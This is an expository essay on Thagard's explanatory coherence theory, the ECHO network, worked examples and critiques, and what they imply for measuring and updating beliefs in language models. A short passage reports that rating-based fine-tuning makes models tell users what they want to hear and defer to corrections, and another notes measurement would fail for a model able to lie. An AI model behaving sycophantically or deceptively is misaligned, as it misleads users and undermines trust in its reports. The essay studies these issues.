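# Models of explanatory coherence in humans and what they predict about belief updating in language models

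## Explanatory coherence and belief in language models: the basic ideas

Explanatory coherence is the degree to which a set of propositions fit together because some of them explain others. A proposition is a statement that can be true or false, such as "Jim wrote these poems". Since 1989, psychologists and philosophers have used explanatory coherence to model how people change their minds. In these models, when new information upsets a person's beliefs, the person moves towards the most coherent set of beliefs. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also change their answers when they receive new information, and the models of human belief predict how those answers should change.

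*Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning* (Simon and Read, 2023) describes a study by Esch that the psychologist Fritz Heider reported in 1958. Participants read about Bob, who thinks Jim is very stupid and a bore. Bob reads some poems and likes them so much that he tracks down the author to shake his hand. The author turns out to be Jim. Asked how Bob would react, 46% of participants said he would think better of Jim, and 29% said he would think worse of the poems. Most of the others resolved the conflict differently, for instance by saying Bob would doubt that Jim had written the poems. Hardly anyone expected Bob to keep all his opinions unchanged.

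Bob has three propositions to reconcile: Jim is stupid, the poems are good, and Jim wrote the poems. They don't strictly contradict each other, since a stupid man might write a fine poem, but together they leave the quality of the poems unexplained. One proposition explains another when it gives a reason why the other is true. For example, "Jim is cleverer than he looks" would help explain why Jim's poems are good. This proposition is a hypothesis, meaning that Bob would accept it because of what it explains. His evidence is what he has observed, namely his enjoyment of the poems and whatever led him to think Jim wrote them.

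Any of the three repairs would restore the fit, and logic does not settle which one Bob should make. In theories of coherence, the choice generally depends on how firmly Bob holds each proposition and which other beliefs rest on it. If he has known Jim for twenty years and has read the poems only once, he should revise his belief about the poems. Simon and Read picture the beliefs as a network, with positive links between elements that go together and negative links between elements that conflict. The network is coherent when positively linked elements are accepted or rejected together and only one of any two negatively linked elements is accepted. Positive links in their network can join any elements that go together, including likes and dislikes. Explanatory coherence is the narrower case in which the links come from explanation, and Paul Thagard's computer program ECHO works out which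 propositions to accept in that case. People also change how they rate the evidence to fit the conclusion they are reaching, which psychologists call a coherence shift.

Participants in Esch's study predicted Bob's reaction and did not have to revise any opinion of their own, so the percentages measure what people expect of a believer. The study does not show whether the 46% or the 29% gave the better answer.

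### Where a language model's answers come from

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a long series of computations called layers, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The output is a probability for every token that might come next. After "New Orleans is in", for example, a good model assigns a high probability to "Louisiana" and a very low one to "banana" (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). To produce a whole answer, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

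Those probabilities depend on the model's weights and its context. The weights are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. In pre-training, the model predicts how passages of text continue, and each prediction is followed by a small adjustment that makes the actual next token more probable. In fine-tuning, developers commonly have people rate the model's answers, then train it to give answers like those rated highly. After that, the weights mostly stay fixed while the public uses the model. The context is the text the model is currently given, which consists of the prompt, any documents in it, and the conversation so far. Parametric knowledge is what a model can answer from its weights, without help from the prompt.

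Suppose a language model wrongly denies that a viper is a vertebrate. A user can paste a page of zoology into the prompt, which may change the answer while the page stays in the context. A developer can instead change the model's weights, either by further training or by a knowledge edit, which is a targeted change meant to replace one fact. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, point out that added text affects only prompts that contain it, whereas new weights can affect the answer to any prompt. This reach is useful because an edit that makes the model call a viper a vertebrate should also make it affirm that a viper has a brain. But the same edit could wrongly change the model's answer on whether vipers are venomous.

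The remaining way is correction during a conversation, when a user tells the model that its answer is wrong. Mechanically, this only adds context, but it deserves separate treatment because the context now includes the model's own earlier answer and the user's disagreement with it. Herrmann and Levinstein remark that fine-tuning on human ratings makes models better at telling users "what they want to hear". A model that switches its answer after a correction may have weighed the new claim against everything else in its context, or it may have deferred to the user.

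Only some of this resembles Bob's predicament. Reading a page and hearing an objection have obvious human counterparts, but the closest counterpart to a knowledge edit is brain surgery. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) classes editing and fine-tuning as external modifications, which are changes made to a model rather than its own responses to reasons. The paper adds that the result can still be judged, because a model's beliefs ought to cohere however it came to have them.

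### Measuring what a model believes

The simplest method is to ask. A researcher can ask whether a proposition is true, or request a confidence between 0 and 100.

A second method skips the written answer and reads the probabilities behind it. Hofweber and colleagues propose an exact recipe for a model's credence, meaning its degree of belief expressed as a probability. Put the question "Is it the case that p?" to the model. Add up the probabilities of all the continuations that assent ("yes", "sure", "indeed") and call the total as(p). Do the same for those that dissent and call it ds(p). Then

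cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

If assenting continuations have a total probability of 0.6, dissenting ones 0.2, and evasions the remaining 0.2, the credence is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The formula deliberately doesn't require the credences in p and not-p to add up to 1, so that researchers can detect when a model is incoherent. This method captures only the belief that a model reveals in its answers, and Hofweber and colleagues accept that it would fail for a model able to lie.

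A probe is a small separate program that uses the numbers from a layer of the network to estimate whether the model treats a sentence as true. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to judging from a brain scan whether someone believes a claim. Probes can also mislead. In earlier work, the two philosophers re-examined probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained to separate true sentences from false ones. Accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the set included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", so the probes had picked up something other than truth.

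These methods often disagree, at least in small models. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested five models of 0.5 to 7 billion weights on factual questions and mathematics. They asked for confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, a verbal label, and a choice between answering and passing, where a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two. The formats barely correlated with one another (0.13, −0.07 and 0.25, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Most of the numerical replies were 90 or higher, but in 26.8% of those cases the model passed when given the choice, even though a respondent who was 90% sure would gain 0.7 points on average by answering. Stated confidence also had almost no correlation with probe results or with the consistency of a model's answers over repeated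 samples, although those two measures agreed moderately with each other.

Other studies find information inside a model that does not appear in its answers. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a model with 0.6 billion weights answered "yes" to all 1,200 items of a verification test in which half the correct answers were "no". A probe of its internal states classified 89.8% of the items correctly. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that in games with hidden information, probes described the situation more accurately than the models' own statements in four cases out of five. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) looked at signals available before a model tries to produce a word. A probe and the probability of the token "Yes" both predicted failure reliably better than chance, but the model's stated rating did not.

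Evidence suggests that the strongest models do have stable beliefs to measure. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave a range of models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting social science experiments. They used 16 different prompts for each case, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. From some of the replies, they inferred a single number per case, the supposed degree of belief, and used it to predict the rest. The predictions ranked outcomes correctly roughly 80% to 95% of the time for highly capable models, but much less often for weaker ones. Asking the capable models for a probability measured their beliefs fairly well. The discord that Ghosh and colleagues found may therefore be largely a weakness of small models, but the two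 studies used different tasks and the question remains open. Smolin and Wilder also found that beliefs shift while a model reasons, so measurements taken before and after reasoning can differ.

All of this concerns one proposition at a time. A model could give the same answer to 16 versions of a question about Jim and still fail to connect Jim with the poems. Testing for connections requires linked questions, which Hase and colleagues used in 2021 on models of about 100 million weights, tiny by present standards. On one set of questions the models gave the same answer to two wordings only 69.5% of the time, and on another set 25.8%. When a model correctly accepted a fact, it also correctly answered a question that followed from the fact 85.6% of the time, though it could do so by knowing both facts separately. In the reverse direction, a model that denies that a viper has a brain should also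 deny that it is a vertebrate, but the models followed rules of this kind only 16.5% of the time.

### Whether these states are beliefs

Hofweber and colleagues argue that a belief, unlike a daydream, is defective if it is false. Pre-training holds a network only to the standard of predicting text, and text on the internet often contradicts itself. On their view, a model that has only been pre-trained therefore has no beliefs, even if it represents the world. It is arational, so nothing has gone wrong when its answers conflict. Fine-tuning for truthfulness makes truth a standard for the model's internal states. Contradictions among those states are then failures, and norms of coherence apply to the model as they do to people.

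They extend this to credences with an argument from the philosopher James Joyce. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 in rain and 0.7 in no rain. Its score is the sum of the squared distances of each credence from the truth (1 for true, 0 for false), and lower is better. The model scores 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.58 whether or not it rains, while credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would score 0.50 either way. For any credences that break the rules of probability, some set that obeys them scores better whatever happens, so a system that aims at truth has reason to obey the rules.

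The appeal to "truthfulness" is a weak spot because human raters reward what they believe is true, and Hofweber and colleagues concede that this may not tie a model closely enough to the truth. They also concede that, in practice, when a fine-tuned model contradicts itself, we can't tell from its answers alone whether it has failed to keep its beliefs consistent or has correctly predicted contradictory text.

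Herrmann and Levinstein focus less on what a state is for than on its role in the network. They consider an internal pattern belief-like to the degree that it is accurate on settled questions, coherent, uniform across subjects, and used by the model in choosing its output. By coherence they mean logical and probabilistic consistency, including the same verdict on "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". Their definition does not involve explanation. Without some coherence of this sort, we couldn't say what the model believes. But coherence alone can't identify belief, because too many other things have the same structure. For example, people who accept a sentence mostly reject its negation, so a pattern that tracked what most Westerners believe would look coherent too. The same worry applies to explanatory coherence, since the plot of a good detective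 novel contains many propositions that explain one another even though the events are fictional.

The two accounts disagree about pre-trained models. Herrmann and Levinstein deny that a training objective determines how a system achieves it. Evolution selected for reproduction, yet humans track the truth at least some of the time. Hofweber and colleagues could accept this and still maintain that tracking truth as a means to predicting text is not believing. The disagreement matters less for chat models, which have been fine-tuned, because both accounts allow that such models might have beliefs.

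Comparing models with people requires only a modest notion of belief. Hase and colleagues borrow one from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who attributed beliefs to raccoons because doing so helps predict what they do. In that sense, a model believes a proposition to the extent that it affirms the proposition across rewordings and acts on it when it is relevant. This doesn't require deciding whether models are conscious or understand anything. The definition must leave out how well a proposition fits with others, because otherwise a model's beliefs would cohere by definition and no experiment could test whether they do.

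## Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence and the ECHO program

Hardly anyone in Esch's study expected Bob to keep all his opinions, but predicting which one he will give up requires rules about which beliefs fit together. *Explanatory coherence* (Thagard, 1989) proposed seven such rules, which Thagard built into the ECHO program. He meant them to cover scientific theories, legal cases and everyday reasoning. He kept revising the rules, and *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence* (Thagard, 1997) gives the revised version below.

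Many of the examples come from optics. In *Waves, Particles, and Explanatory Coherence*, Eliasmith and Thagard (1997) applied ECHO to the dispute over whether light is a wave or a stream of particles. Newton's authority had kept the particle theory in favour for most of the eighteenth century, but by the 1830s the wave theory had displaced it.

### The seven principles

In Thagard's theory, coherence between propositions is symmetric, and so is conflict. If "light is a wave" coheres with "light reflects", then "light reflects" coheres with "light is a wave". Thagard appeals to the everyday idea of holding together, which has no direction, unlike logical implication. For example, "this is a viper" implies "this is a vertebrate", but not the reverse. Because coherence is symmetric, a well-supported theory can support a doubtful observation, and vice versa.

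Most links come from the principle of explanation, which has three parts. A hypothesis coheres with whatever it explains, whether that is evidence or another hypothesis. Hypotheses that together explain something cohere with one another. The more hypotheses an explanation needs, the weaker these links are. For example, "Light is a wave" explains the colours of thin plates by itself, but the particle theory also needs Newton's "theory of fits", so its links to the same evidence are weaker. This third part reflects scientists' distrust of theories that need a new assumption for each awkward fact. Explanation must also be stricter than implication here. If general relativity implies the motion of the planets, then so does general relativity combined with today's baseball scores, but the scores are not part of the explanation.

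Analogy can also create coherence. Thomas Young, who revived the wave theory of light, compared the motion of light to that of sound. If "sound is a wave" explains why sound echoes, and "light is a wave" explains why light reflects, then the two hypotheses cohere, and so do the two observations. Similar statements cohere in this way only if they play matching roles in similar explanations. Philosophers disagree about whether an analogy can support a theory or only suggest one. Thagard thinks it can support one, because scientists such as Darwin used analogies to defend theories they already had.

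Under the next principle, data priority, a report of an observation has some acceptability of its own. A scientist who reads 0.5 on a dial has a reason to believe the reading before anyone explains it, because we know from experience that such readings are usually right. Thagard extends this to generalisations from observations, and gives similar trust to results in carefully refereed journals. But even an observation can be rejected if it fits only with propositions that are themselves unacceptable.

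In Thagard's theory, contradictory propositions incohere, meaning they resist being held together. They may be a statement and its negation, or a pair like "this ball is black all over" and "this ball is white all over", which contradict each other because of what the words mean. In the optics case, the particle theory implied that the mass and shape of a slit should affect how light spreads after passing through it, but experiments found no such effect.

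The principle of competition covers rival hypotheses that could both be true. A meteorite and a fall in sea level might both have helped kill the dinosaurs, yet scientists generally treat the two hypotheses as alternatives. Two hypotheses that explain the same thing incohere unless they are explanatorily connected, meaning that one helps explain the other or that together they help explain something. In 1989 Thagard broadened the idea of contradiction to cover such cases, and he later added competition as a separate principle. The principle is only a presumption, since a patient can have two diseases at once, and someone has to identify the connection before ECHO stops treating the diagnoses as rivals.

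Finally, the acceptability of a proposition depends on how well it coheres with all the others. Counting the propositions that cohere or conflict with it isn't enough, because their acceptability also matters and depends in turn on further propositions. A proposition is also less acceptable if it leaves a lot unexplained. For example, economists would be right not to adopt a theory that explained the stock market crashes of 1929 and 1987 but no others, even if it were the best available.

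### How ECHO turns the principles into a network

A person gives ECHO a list of propositions and states which ones explain, contradict or are analogous to others, and which are data. ECHO creates a unit for each proposition and links units with a positive (excitatory) weight if their propositions cohere and a negative (inhibitory) weight if they incohere. Each link has the same weight in both directions. ECHO automatically identifies competing hypotheses by looking for those that explain the same thing but are not connected to each other.

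The default weights are 0.04 for excitatory links and −0.06 for inhibitory links. Eliasmith and Thagard note that ECHO halves the excitatory weights to 0.02 if two hypotheses are needed to explain something. By the same rule, five hypotheses would reduce them to 0.008. To implement data priority, ECHO adds an evidence unit with an activation fixed at 1 and links it to every proposition that reports an observation. All other units normally start at 0, which represents neither acceptance nor rejection.

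ECHO then updates all the activations together, over and over. For each unit j it first works out the net input, which is the sum of the neighbours' activations, each multiplied by the weight of the link:

net_j = Σ w_ij a_i(t)

Here a_i(t) is the activation of unit i after t rounds and w_ij is the weight of the link between i and j. The new activation is

a_j(t+1) = a_j(t)(1 − d) + net_j (1 − a_j(t)), if net_j is positive;

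a_j(t+1) = a_j(t)(1 − d) + net_j (a_j(t) + 1), otherwise.

The decay d is 0.05, so a unit with no input loses 5% of its activation each round. The terms in the last brackets reduce the input's effect as the activation nears its limits of 1 or −1.

A unit settles when its input offsets its decay. Setting a_j(t+1) equal to a_j(t) gives a = net / (0.05 + |net|). An observation that nothing explains, with a link of 0.04 to the evidence unit, therefore settles at 0.04 / 0.09 = 0.44. If it also contradicts a proposition with activation a, its net input is 0.04 − 0.06a, which turns negative once a exceeds two-thirds. With these weights, a single theory with activation above two-thirds is enough to make ECHO reject a lone observation, but a theory with activation 0.5 is not.

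An ECHO network isn't guaranteed to settle, since activation could circulate indefinitely. But Thagard found that networks settled well as long as excitation was weak relative to inhibition, and that large networks took no more rounds to settle than small ones.

### A worked example

Suppose the street is wet (E1) and the lawn is wet (E2). Rain overnight (H1) would explain both, but a sprinkler (H2) would explain only the wet lawn. The hypotheses compete because both explain E2, although it might have rained while the sprinkler was on. This example is not Thagard's, and the figures for it come from iterating his equation with his default values and evidence links of 0.04.

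After one round, E1 and E2 are at 0.04 and both hypotheses are still at 0. In the second round, H1 (rain) reaches 0.0032 and H2 (the sprinkler) reaches 0.0016, because rain explains two observations and the sprinkler explains one. H2 keeps rising for a while, but its net input is 0.04 × E2 − 0.06 × H1, which turns negative once H1 is more than two-thirds as active as E2. The network settles with rain accepted at 0.51 and the sprinkler rejected at −0.17. We can check the figure for rain from its neighbours' activations to three decimal places. Its net input is 0.04 × 0.548 + 0.04 × 0.518 + 0.06 × 0.167 = 0.0527, and 0.0527 / 0.1027 = 0.51.

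We also observe that the sprinkler's tap is dripping (E3) and the water meter has moved (E4). Only the sprinkler explains these observations.

| Proposition | Activation at first | Activation with E3 and E4 |
|---|---|---|
| H1: it rained | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| H2: the sprinkler ran | −0.17 | 0.53 |
| E1: the street is wet | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| E2: the lawn is wet | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| E3: the tap is dripping | – | 0.55 |
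| E4: the meter has moved | – | 0.55 |

The sprinkler hypothesis is now accepted more strongly than rain, which remains weakly accepted because nothing else explains the wet street. More surprisingly, the activation of the wet street also falls, from 0.55 to 0.48, although there has been no new observation of it. This happens because links are symmetric, so weakening an explanation also weakens the evidence it explains. The activation of the wet lawn, which the sprinkler explains, rises. This is a small example of a coherence shift, and it follows from the equation without any added assumption about bias.

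If we delete E3 and E4, the network returns to its original state. ECHO keeps no trace of deleted propositions, so it predicts that fully withdrawing evidence fully undoes its effect. If it turns out that nobody checked the tap or the meter, we could instead disconnect E3 and E4 from the evidence unit but leave them in the network as things the sprinkler would explain. The sprinkler's activation then falls to −0.41, well below its original −0.17, and rain's rises to 0.57. The activations of the two unobserved consequences fall with the sprinkler's and lower it further. The theory doesn't specify which treatment to use, so anyone using ECHO to predict the effect of a retraction has to choose between them.

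### What the historical simulations show

In the 1989 article, Thagard tested ECHO on Lavoisier's argument for oxygen over phlogiston theory, Darwin's argument for evolution over creationism, and some legal disputes. By 1997 the most complex network was a model of Copernicus's case against Ptolemy, which Thagard had built with Nowak. It has 143 propositions, of which 80 are explanatory hypotheses. ECHO finds 214 competing pairs among them, and one important Copernican hypothesis competes with more than 20 Ptolemaic ones. For some observations, five Ptolemaic hypotheses together provide one explanation and five Copernican hypotheses together provide another.

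One Copernican proposition is that the sun is immobile at the centre of the universe. It contradicts two Ptolemaic propositions that are compatible with each other: that the Earth is always at the centre of the heavenly sphere, and that the sun circles the Earth eastward once a year. If the Copernican proposition gains activation, it lowers the activation of both, which in turn lowers the activation of the hypotheses that join them in explanations. Thagard regards this as a strength of the model, because scientific theories have usually been accepted or rejected as wholes.

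Eliasmith and Thagard took the input for their optics simulation from a table that Baden Powell, a clergyman and wave theorist, published in 1833 to compare the wave and particle theories of light. The 31 propositions are two wave hypotheses, five particle hypotheses, 23 pieces of evidence and one false prediction about slits. The wave theory explains 21 pieces of evidence, all but one of them with a single hypothesis. The particle theory explains 11, and for four of those it needs a second hypothesis. ECHO settles with an activation of 0.94 for "light is a wave" and −0.85 for "light is a series of particles". It also rejects Newton's theory of fits, at −0.57.

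These runs show that applying the seven principles to real scientific arguments, with all their auxiliary assumptions, can produce a clear result. They are weaker evidence about how scientists changed their minds. The modellers knew which theory had won, and they took the explanations from people who had argued for it. Powell chose which phenomena to list in his table, although he believed it was impartial, and Eliasmith and Thagard point out that two later historians of the debate did not call it unfair. In the Copernican case, few astronomers adopted the new system in the decades after Copernicus published it in 1543, so a network that favours it does not describe what most of them believed. It may describe what Copernicus believed, or what the others ought to have concluded.

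### A person decides what explains what

Everything ECHO computes follows from links that a person has specified between propositions, so it would treat "light is a wave" in the same way if the label were "H7". Critics raised this point in the commentaries that *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published with the 1989 article. McDermott suggested that the output might reflect only the structure of the links and not the content of the problem. Cheng and Keane argued that, without an account of the mental processes behind explanation, "explains" means little more than "is connected to". Achinstein doubted that the theory could be used at all without a definition of explanation.

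Thagard conceded that he had no theory covering every kind of explanation, but he denied that he needed one to infer that the best explanation is acceptable. His principles apply to explanations that scientists have proposed. In the optics paper, he and Eliasmith add that explanation in optics is plausibly causal, as when light reflects because it is a wave. This seems a fair answer to Achinstein, since juries also weigh explanations without defining "explanation". It is a poorer answer to McDermott, because if two honest people can list different explanations for the same case, ECHO will produce different results, and the theory offers no way to choose between their lists.

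The optics input shows how much judgment goes into such a list. Powell graded each explanation as perfect, imperfect or missing. Eliasmith and Thagard gave the imperfect explanations the same strength as the perfect ones, although ECHO allows the user to give an explanation a lower strength. This simplification mostly favoured the particle theory, which lost, because six of its 11 explanations were imperfect, against three of the wave theory's 21. The simplification therefore can't account for the wave theory's win, but it might change the result when two theories are more closely matched.

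Hobbs questioned whether ECHO was needed and proposed scoring each theory by the number of pieces of evidence it explains minus the number of hypotheses it uses. In the optics case this gives 21 − 2 = 19 for waves and 11 − 5 = 6 for particles, so counting favors the wave theory, as ECHO does. Thagard replied that the two methods can disagree. They do in a simple example where a window is broken, and either a boy threw a stone or a bird flew into it. With ECHO's default values, the two hypotheses tie at 0.17. A further hypothesis, that the boy was angry with the owner, would explain why he threw the stone. Adding it makes counting favor the bird, because the boy's story now uses an extra hypothesis. ECHO instead raises the stone to 0.41 and lowers the bird to −0.08, because a hypothesis gains coherence when another hypothesis explains it.

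The hypothesis that the boy was angry breaks the tie, even though nobody in the example has observed his anger. A detective might well agree that a motive strengthens the case, but this one is conjecture. The example vindicates Thagard against Hobbs, but it also exposes a weakness in the theory, because a believer can strengthen a hypothesis merely by inventing a reason for it.

Achinstein, who has written at length on the wave theory, has a related worry. He thinks a hypothesis must not only explain the evidence but also have independent warrant, meaning some support apart from what it explains. In his account, the wave theorists provided this by arguing that light must be either a wave or a stream of particles, and then eliminating the particles. Eliasmith and Thagard answer that Achinstein never shows the wave theorists arguing inductively that these were the only possibilities. Light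 might have been something else, and they think it was reasonable to compare the two theories available. Their reply is persuasive as history but weaker as a defence of coherence, because the better of two available theories may still be wrong, and twentieth-century physicists found that light has properties of both waves and particles.

### The parameters are chosen for good behaviour

ECHO's results also depend on settings that no experiment determined. *Paul Thagard Explanatory Coherence* (Mills and Gutierrez, 2016) lists five in the 1989 version: tolerance (the strength of excitation relative to inhibition), simplicity impact, analogy impact, skepticism (the decay) and data excitation (the strength of the links to the evidence unit). With five settings to adjust, a critic may suspect that the modeller chose values that made the right theory win.

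Thagard's main defence is that he uses one default set of parameters for every case. For most of the major examples, he also did 1,000 runs with excitation, inhibition and decay at values from 0.01 to 0.1, and ECHO performed well across that range provided that excitation was low relative to inhibition. This answers the charge that he tuned the parameters to fit each case. But he chose the defaults of 0.04, −0.06 and 0.05 because networks tended to settle quickly with them, so they don't measure anything in a human mind.

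Eliasmith and Thagard call the exact weights unimportant. They write that ECHO will not accept both of two contradictory propositions as long as inhibition is stronger than excitation. The rain and sprinkler example shows that this claim is too strong. Competing hypotheses get the same default weight as contradictory ones, yet with all four observations in place ECHO accepts both, with activations of 0.17 and 0.53. Changing the weights can also change which hypotheses ECHO accepts. In the original network with two observations, halving inhibition to −0.03 raises the sprinkler from −0.17 to 0.16, so it is accepted instead of rejected. Rain ranks higher in both cases, with an activation of 0.44 after the change. ECHO's rankings are therefore more reliable than its exact activations or its acceptance threshold of zero for any comparison with people or language models.

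### The principles are fixed in advance

Thagard chose his examples from scientific revolutions. In *New science for old*, the psychologists Mangan and Palmer (1989) argue that ECHO cannot model a revolution, because revolutions also change the standards of explanation. When Galileo's physics replaced Aristotle's, "a stone falls because it seeks its natural place" no longer counted as an explanation, and mathematical prediction became the goal. In ECHO, the seven principles stay fixed while hypotheses and evidence affect each other. Mangan and Palmer compare the principles to Kant's categories, which structure all experience and cannot be revised by it. They conclude that ECHO resembles normal science, scientists' routine work within an accepted framework.

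They sketched an alternative in which the principles are units inside the network. An "analogy" unit, for instance, would gate every link that depends on analogy, so those links would work only while the unit was active. The network could then learn from feedback which kinds of explanation had proved useful, and a series of such changes might occasionally amount to a revolution. They admitted they had not worked out the details.

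Mangan and Palmer's other example was Darwin, who in their view made argument by analogy respectable because he had nothing better. Thagard replied that they had exaggerated how much the principles of explanation vary through history. Paley, Huygens and Fresnel had all argued by analogy before Darwin. This reply answers the Darwin example but not the one about natural places. A defender of ECHO could model Galileo's change by leaving Aristotle's explanations out of the input, but then the person preparing the input would be making the change, not the program. This matters less for ordinary belief change, since Bob can decide what to think of Jim without revising his idea of what an explanation is.

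### Whether ECHO models thinking

Some of the 1989 critics doubted that ECHO describes a psychological process. Cheng and Keane thought it too holistic, since people assess a theory piece by piece and ECHO weighs everything at once. Klayman and Hogarth objected that it models the result of thinking rather than the thinking itself. Thagard answered that short-term memory does limit deliberate thought, but that most judgments of coherence happen unconsciously and in parallel. He allowed that a full model would have to combine ECHO with deliberation.

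People also want some conclusions to be true, but ECHO does not model these desires. O'Rorke raised the role of a reasoner's goals, which Thagard thought affected the hypotheses people come up with more than those they accept. Still, Thagard recognised that people often pick out evidence for the conclusion they prefer, and he planned a version called MOTIV-ECHO that would account for how well beliefs serve a person's goals. A later review of the theory, *Evaluating Explanations in Law, Science, and Everyday Life*, lists emotional thinking and more biologically realistic networks among the extensions then in progress.

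The debate resumed in 1991 with four more commentaries, including Downes's "Empirical investigation or rational reconstruction?", and Thagard (1991) replied to the critics in *Defending explanatory coherence*. Simulations of Copernicus or Young can hardly settle Downes's question, because a reconstruction of the best argument and a description of how the scientist reasoned would use the same published texts. Living people, however, can rate how strongly they believe each proposition before and after seeing new evidence, and psychologists have compared such ratings with ECHO's activations.

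## How explanatory coherence differs from consistency, probability and truth

ECHO is a method for finding a coherent set of beliefs, but its equations don't define coherence. *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (Thagard and Verbeurgt, 1997) defines it without referring to networks or activation. With this definition, we can check ECHO's answers by hand and see why a coherent set of beliefs need not be consistent, probable or true.

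### The coherence problem

A coherence problem starts with a finite set of elements, which here are propositions. Two propositions that cohere have a positive constraint between them, and two that incohere have a negative one. Each constraint has a weight. We divide the propositions into accepted and rejected. A division satisfies a positive constraint if it puts both propositions on the same side, and a negative constraint if it puts them on opposite sides. The problem is to find the division with the highest W, the total weight of the satisfied constraints. Often no division satisfies every constraint.

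In the first rain and sprinkler example, rain explains the wet street and the wet lawn, but the sprinkler explains only the wet lawn. The example is small enough to try every division. With ECHO's default weights, the three explanatory links and two evidence links are 0.04 each and the one conflict is 0.06, for a total of 0.26. The evidence unit always counts as accepted, which leaves four propositions and 2⁴ = 16 divisions. The table shows six of them.

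| Accepted | W, default weights | W, all weights 1 | W, no evidence links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, street, lawn | 0.22 | 5 | 0.14 |
| All four | 0.20 | 5 | 0.12 |
| Sprinkler, street, lawn | 0.18 | 4 | 0.10 |
| Rain, street | 0.18 | 4 | 0.14 |
| Sprinkler, lawn | 0.18 | 4 | 0.14 |
| Sprinkler only | 0.14 | 3 | 0.14 |
| Total weight of constraints | 0.26 | 6 | 0.18 |

The best division accepts rain and both observations and rejects the sprinkler, as ECHO does. Rejecting the sprinkler loses 0.04 by breaking its link with the wet lawn but gains 0.06 by satisfying its conflict with rain. If all weights are equal, the two cancel out, and accepting everything does just as well. Halving the conflict's weight to 0.03 makes accepting everything the best choice, by 0.20 to 0.19, which is why ECHO accepted the sprinkler when we made the same change earlier.

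Without the evidence links, four divisions tie at 0.14. One of them accepts that the sprinkler ran and rejects everything else, including both observations. This happens because the two conditions depend only on whether propositions are on the same side, so swapping the accepted and rejected propositions leaves W unchanged. Only data priority distinguishes acceptance from rejection in the theory.

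In the larger example, ECHO accepted both rain and the sprinkler after we observed the dripping tap and the moving meter, although the two hypotheses compete. The definition shows that this was the most coherent answer, because accepting everything gives a W of 0.36 out of 0.42 and every other division gives at most 0.34.

### Why nobody can compute it exactly

Trying every division soon becomes impossible, since 100 propositions have 2¹⁰⁰ divisions, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰. Thagard and Verbeurgt prove that the coherence problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for solving it is unlikely to exist. Such a method would also quickly solve the NP-complete problems, a large family for which nobody has found a fast method.

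The proof uses one member of that family, MAX CUT. The problem is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many of the lines joining them as possible run between the groups. This is a coherence problem in which every constraint is negative, so a fast method for solving all coherence problems would also solve MAX CUT quickly.

Approximate methods are easier to find. The simplest takes the propositions one at a time and accepts or rejects each, depending on which choice satisfies constraints with more total weight. The result depends on the order, so the method can accept the sprinkler explanation instead of rain. Thagard and Verbeurgt don't recommend it, but they suspect that it partly describes people, whose limited attention and memory may force them to judge coherence locally.

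Semidefinite programming, which Goemans and Williamson applied to MAX CUT in 1994, finds a division whose W is, on average, at least 0.878 of the highest possible. The method represents each proposition as an arrow of length 1 in a space of many dimensions. It arranges the arrows so that cohering propositions point in similar directions and conflicting ones in opposite directions, which a computer can do efficiently. It then cuts the space in half at random, which puts each proposition on one of two sides. If two arrows are at an angle θ, the cut separates them with probability θ/π, and a negative constraint between them contributes (1 − cos θ)/2 of its weight to the arrangement's score. The probability is always at least 0.878 times that fraction, and the same bound holds for positive constraints. The overall bound follows because the arrangement scores at least as high as the best division.

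Since October 2026 we have known that this can't be improved. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes OpenAI's release of an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that doing even slightly better than semidefinite programming is NP-hard for many optimisation problems. Khot, Kindler, Mossel and O'Donnell had already shown that MAX CUT would be one of them if the conjecture was true. MAX CUT is a kind of coherence problem, so no efficient method can guarantee more than 0.878 for every coherence problem unless P = NP.

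ECHO has no such guarantee, but on the examples Thagard and Verbeurgt tried, it gave the same results as semidefinite programming except when there were ties. The limit applies to the hardest cases, and the networks people build from scientific arguments may be much easier to solve.

A person or a language model could also have a W close to the maximum and still accept a proposition that the most coherent division rejects. In the rain example, accepting everything scores 0.20 / 0.22 = 0.91 of the maximum, which is above 0.878, but gives the wrong answer about the sprinkler.

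### Consistency and the AGM rules

A set of propositions is logically consistent if they could all be true together. Consistency is much easier to achieve than coherence. In *Coherence as a Constraint on Scientific Inquiry*, Trpin and Justin borrow an example from the philosopher Laurence BonJour: "this chair is brown", "electrons are negatively charged" and "today is Thursday" are consistent but have nothing to do with each other.

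The most coherent division can be inconsistent. ECHO gives contradictions the same default weight as competition, so if rain and the sprinkler had contradicted each other, accepting both would still have given the highest W in the larger example. Thagard and Verbeurgt treat their two conditions as goals and allow that a theory of truth might need a stricter rule for contradictions. Constraints between pairs can also miss a contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives the example of Jane being taller than Martha, Martha taller than Karen, and Karen taller than Jane. These three statements are inconsistent even though any two of them are compatible. Thagard has replied that programmers can convert such cases into constraints between pairs.

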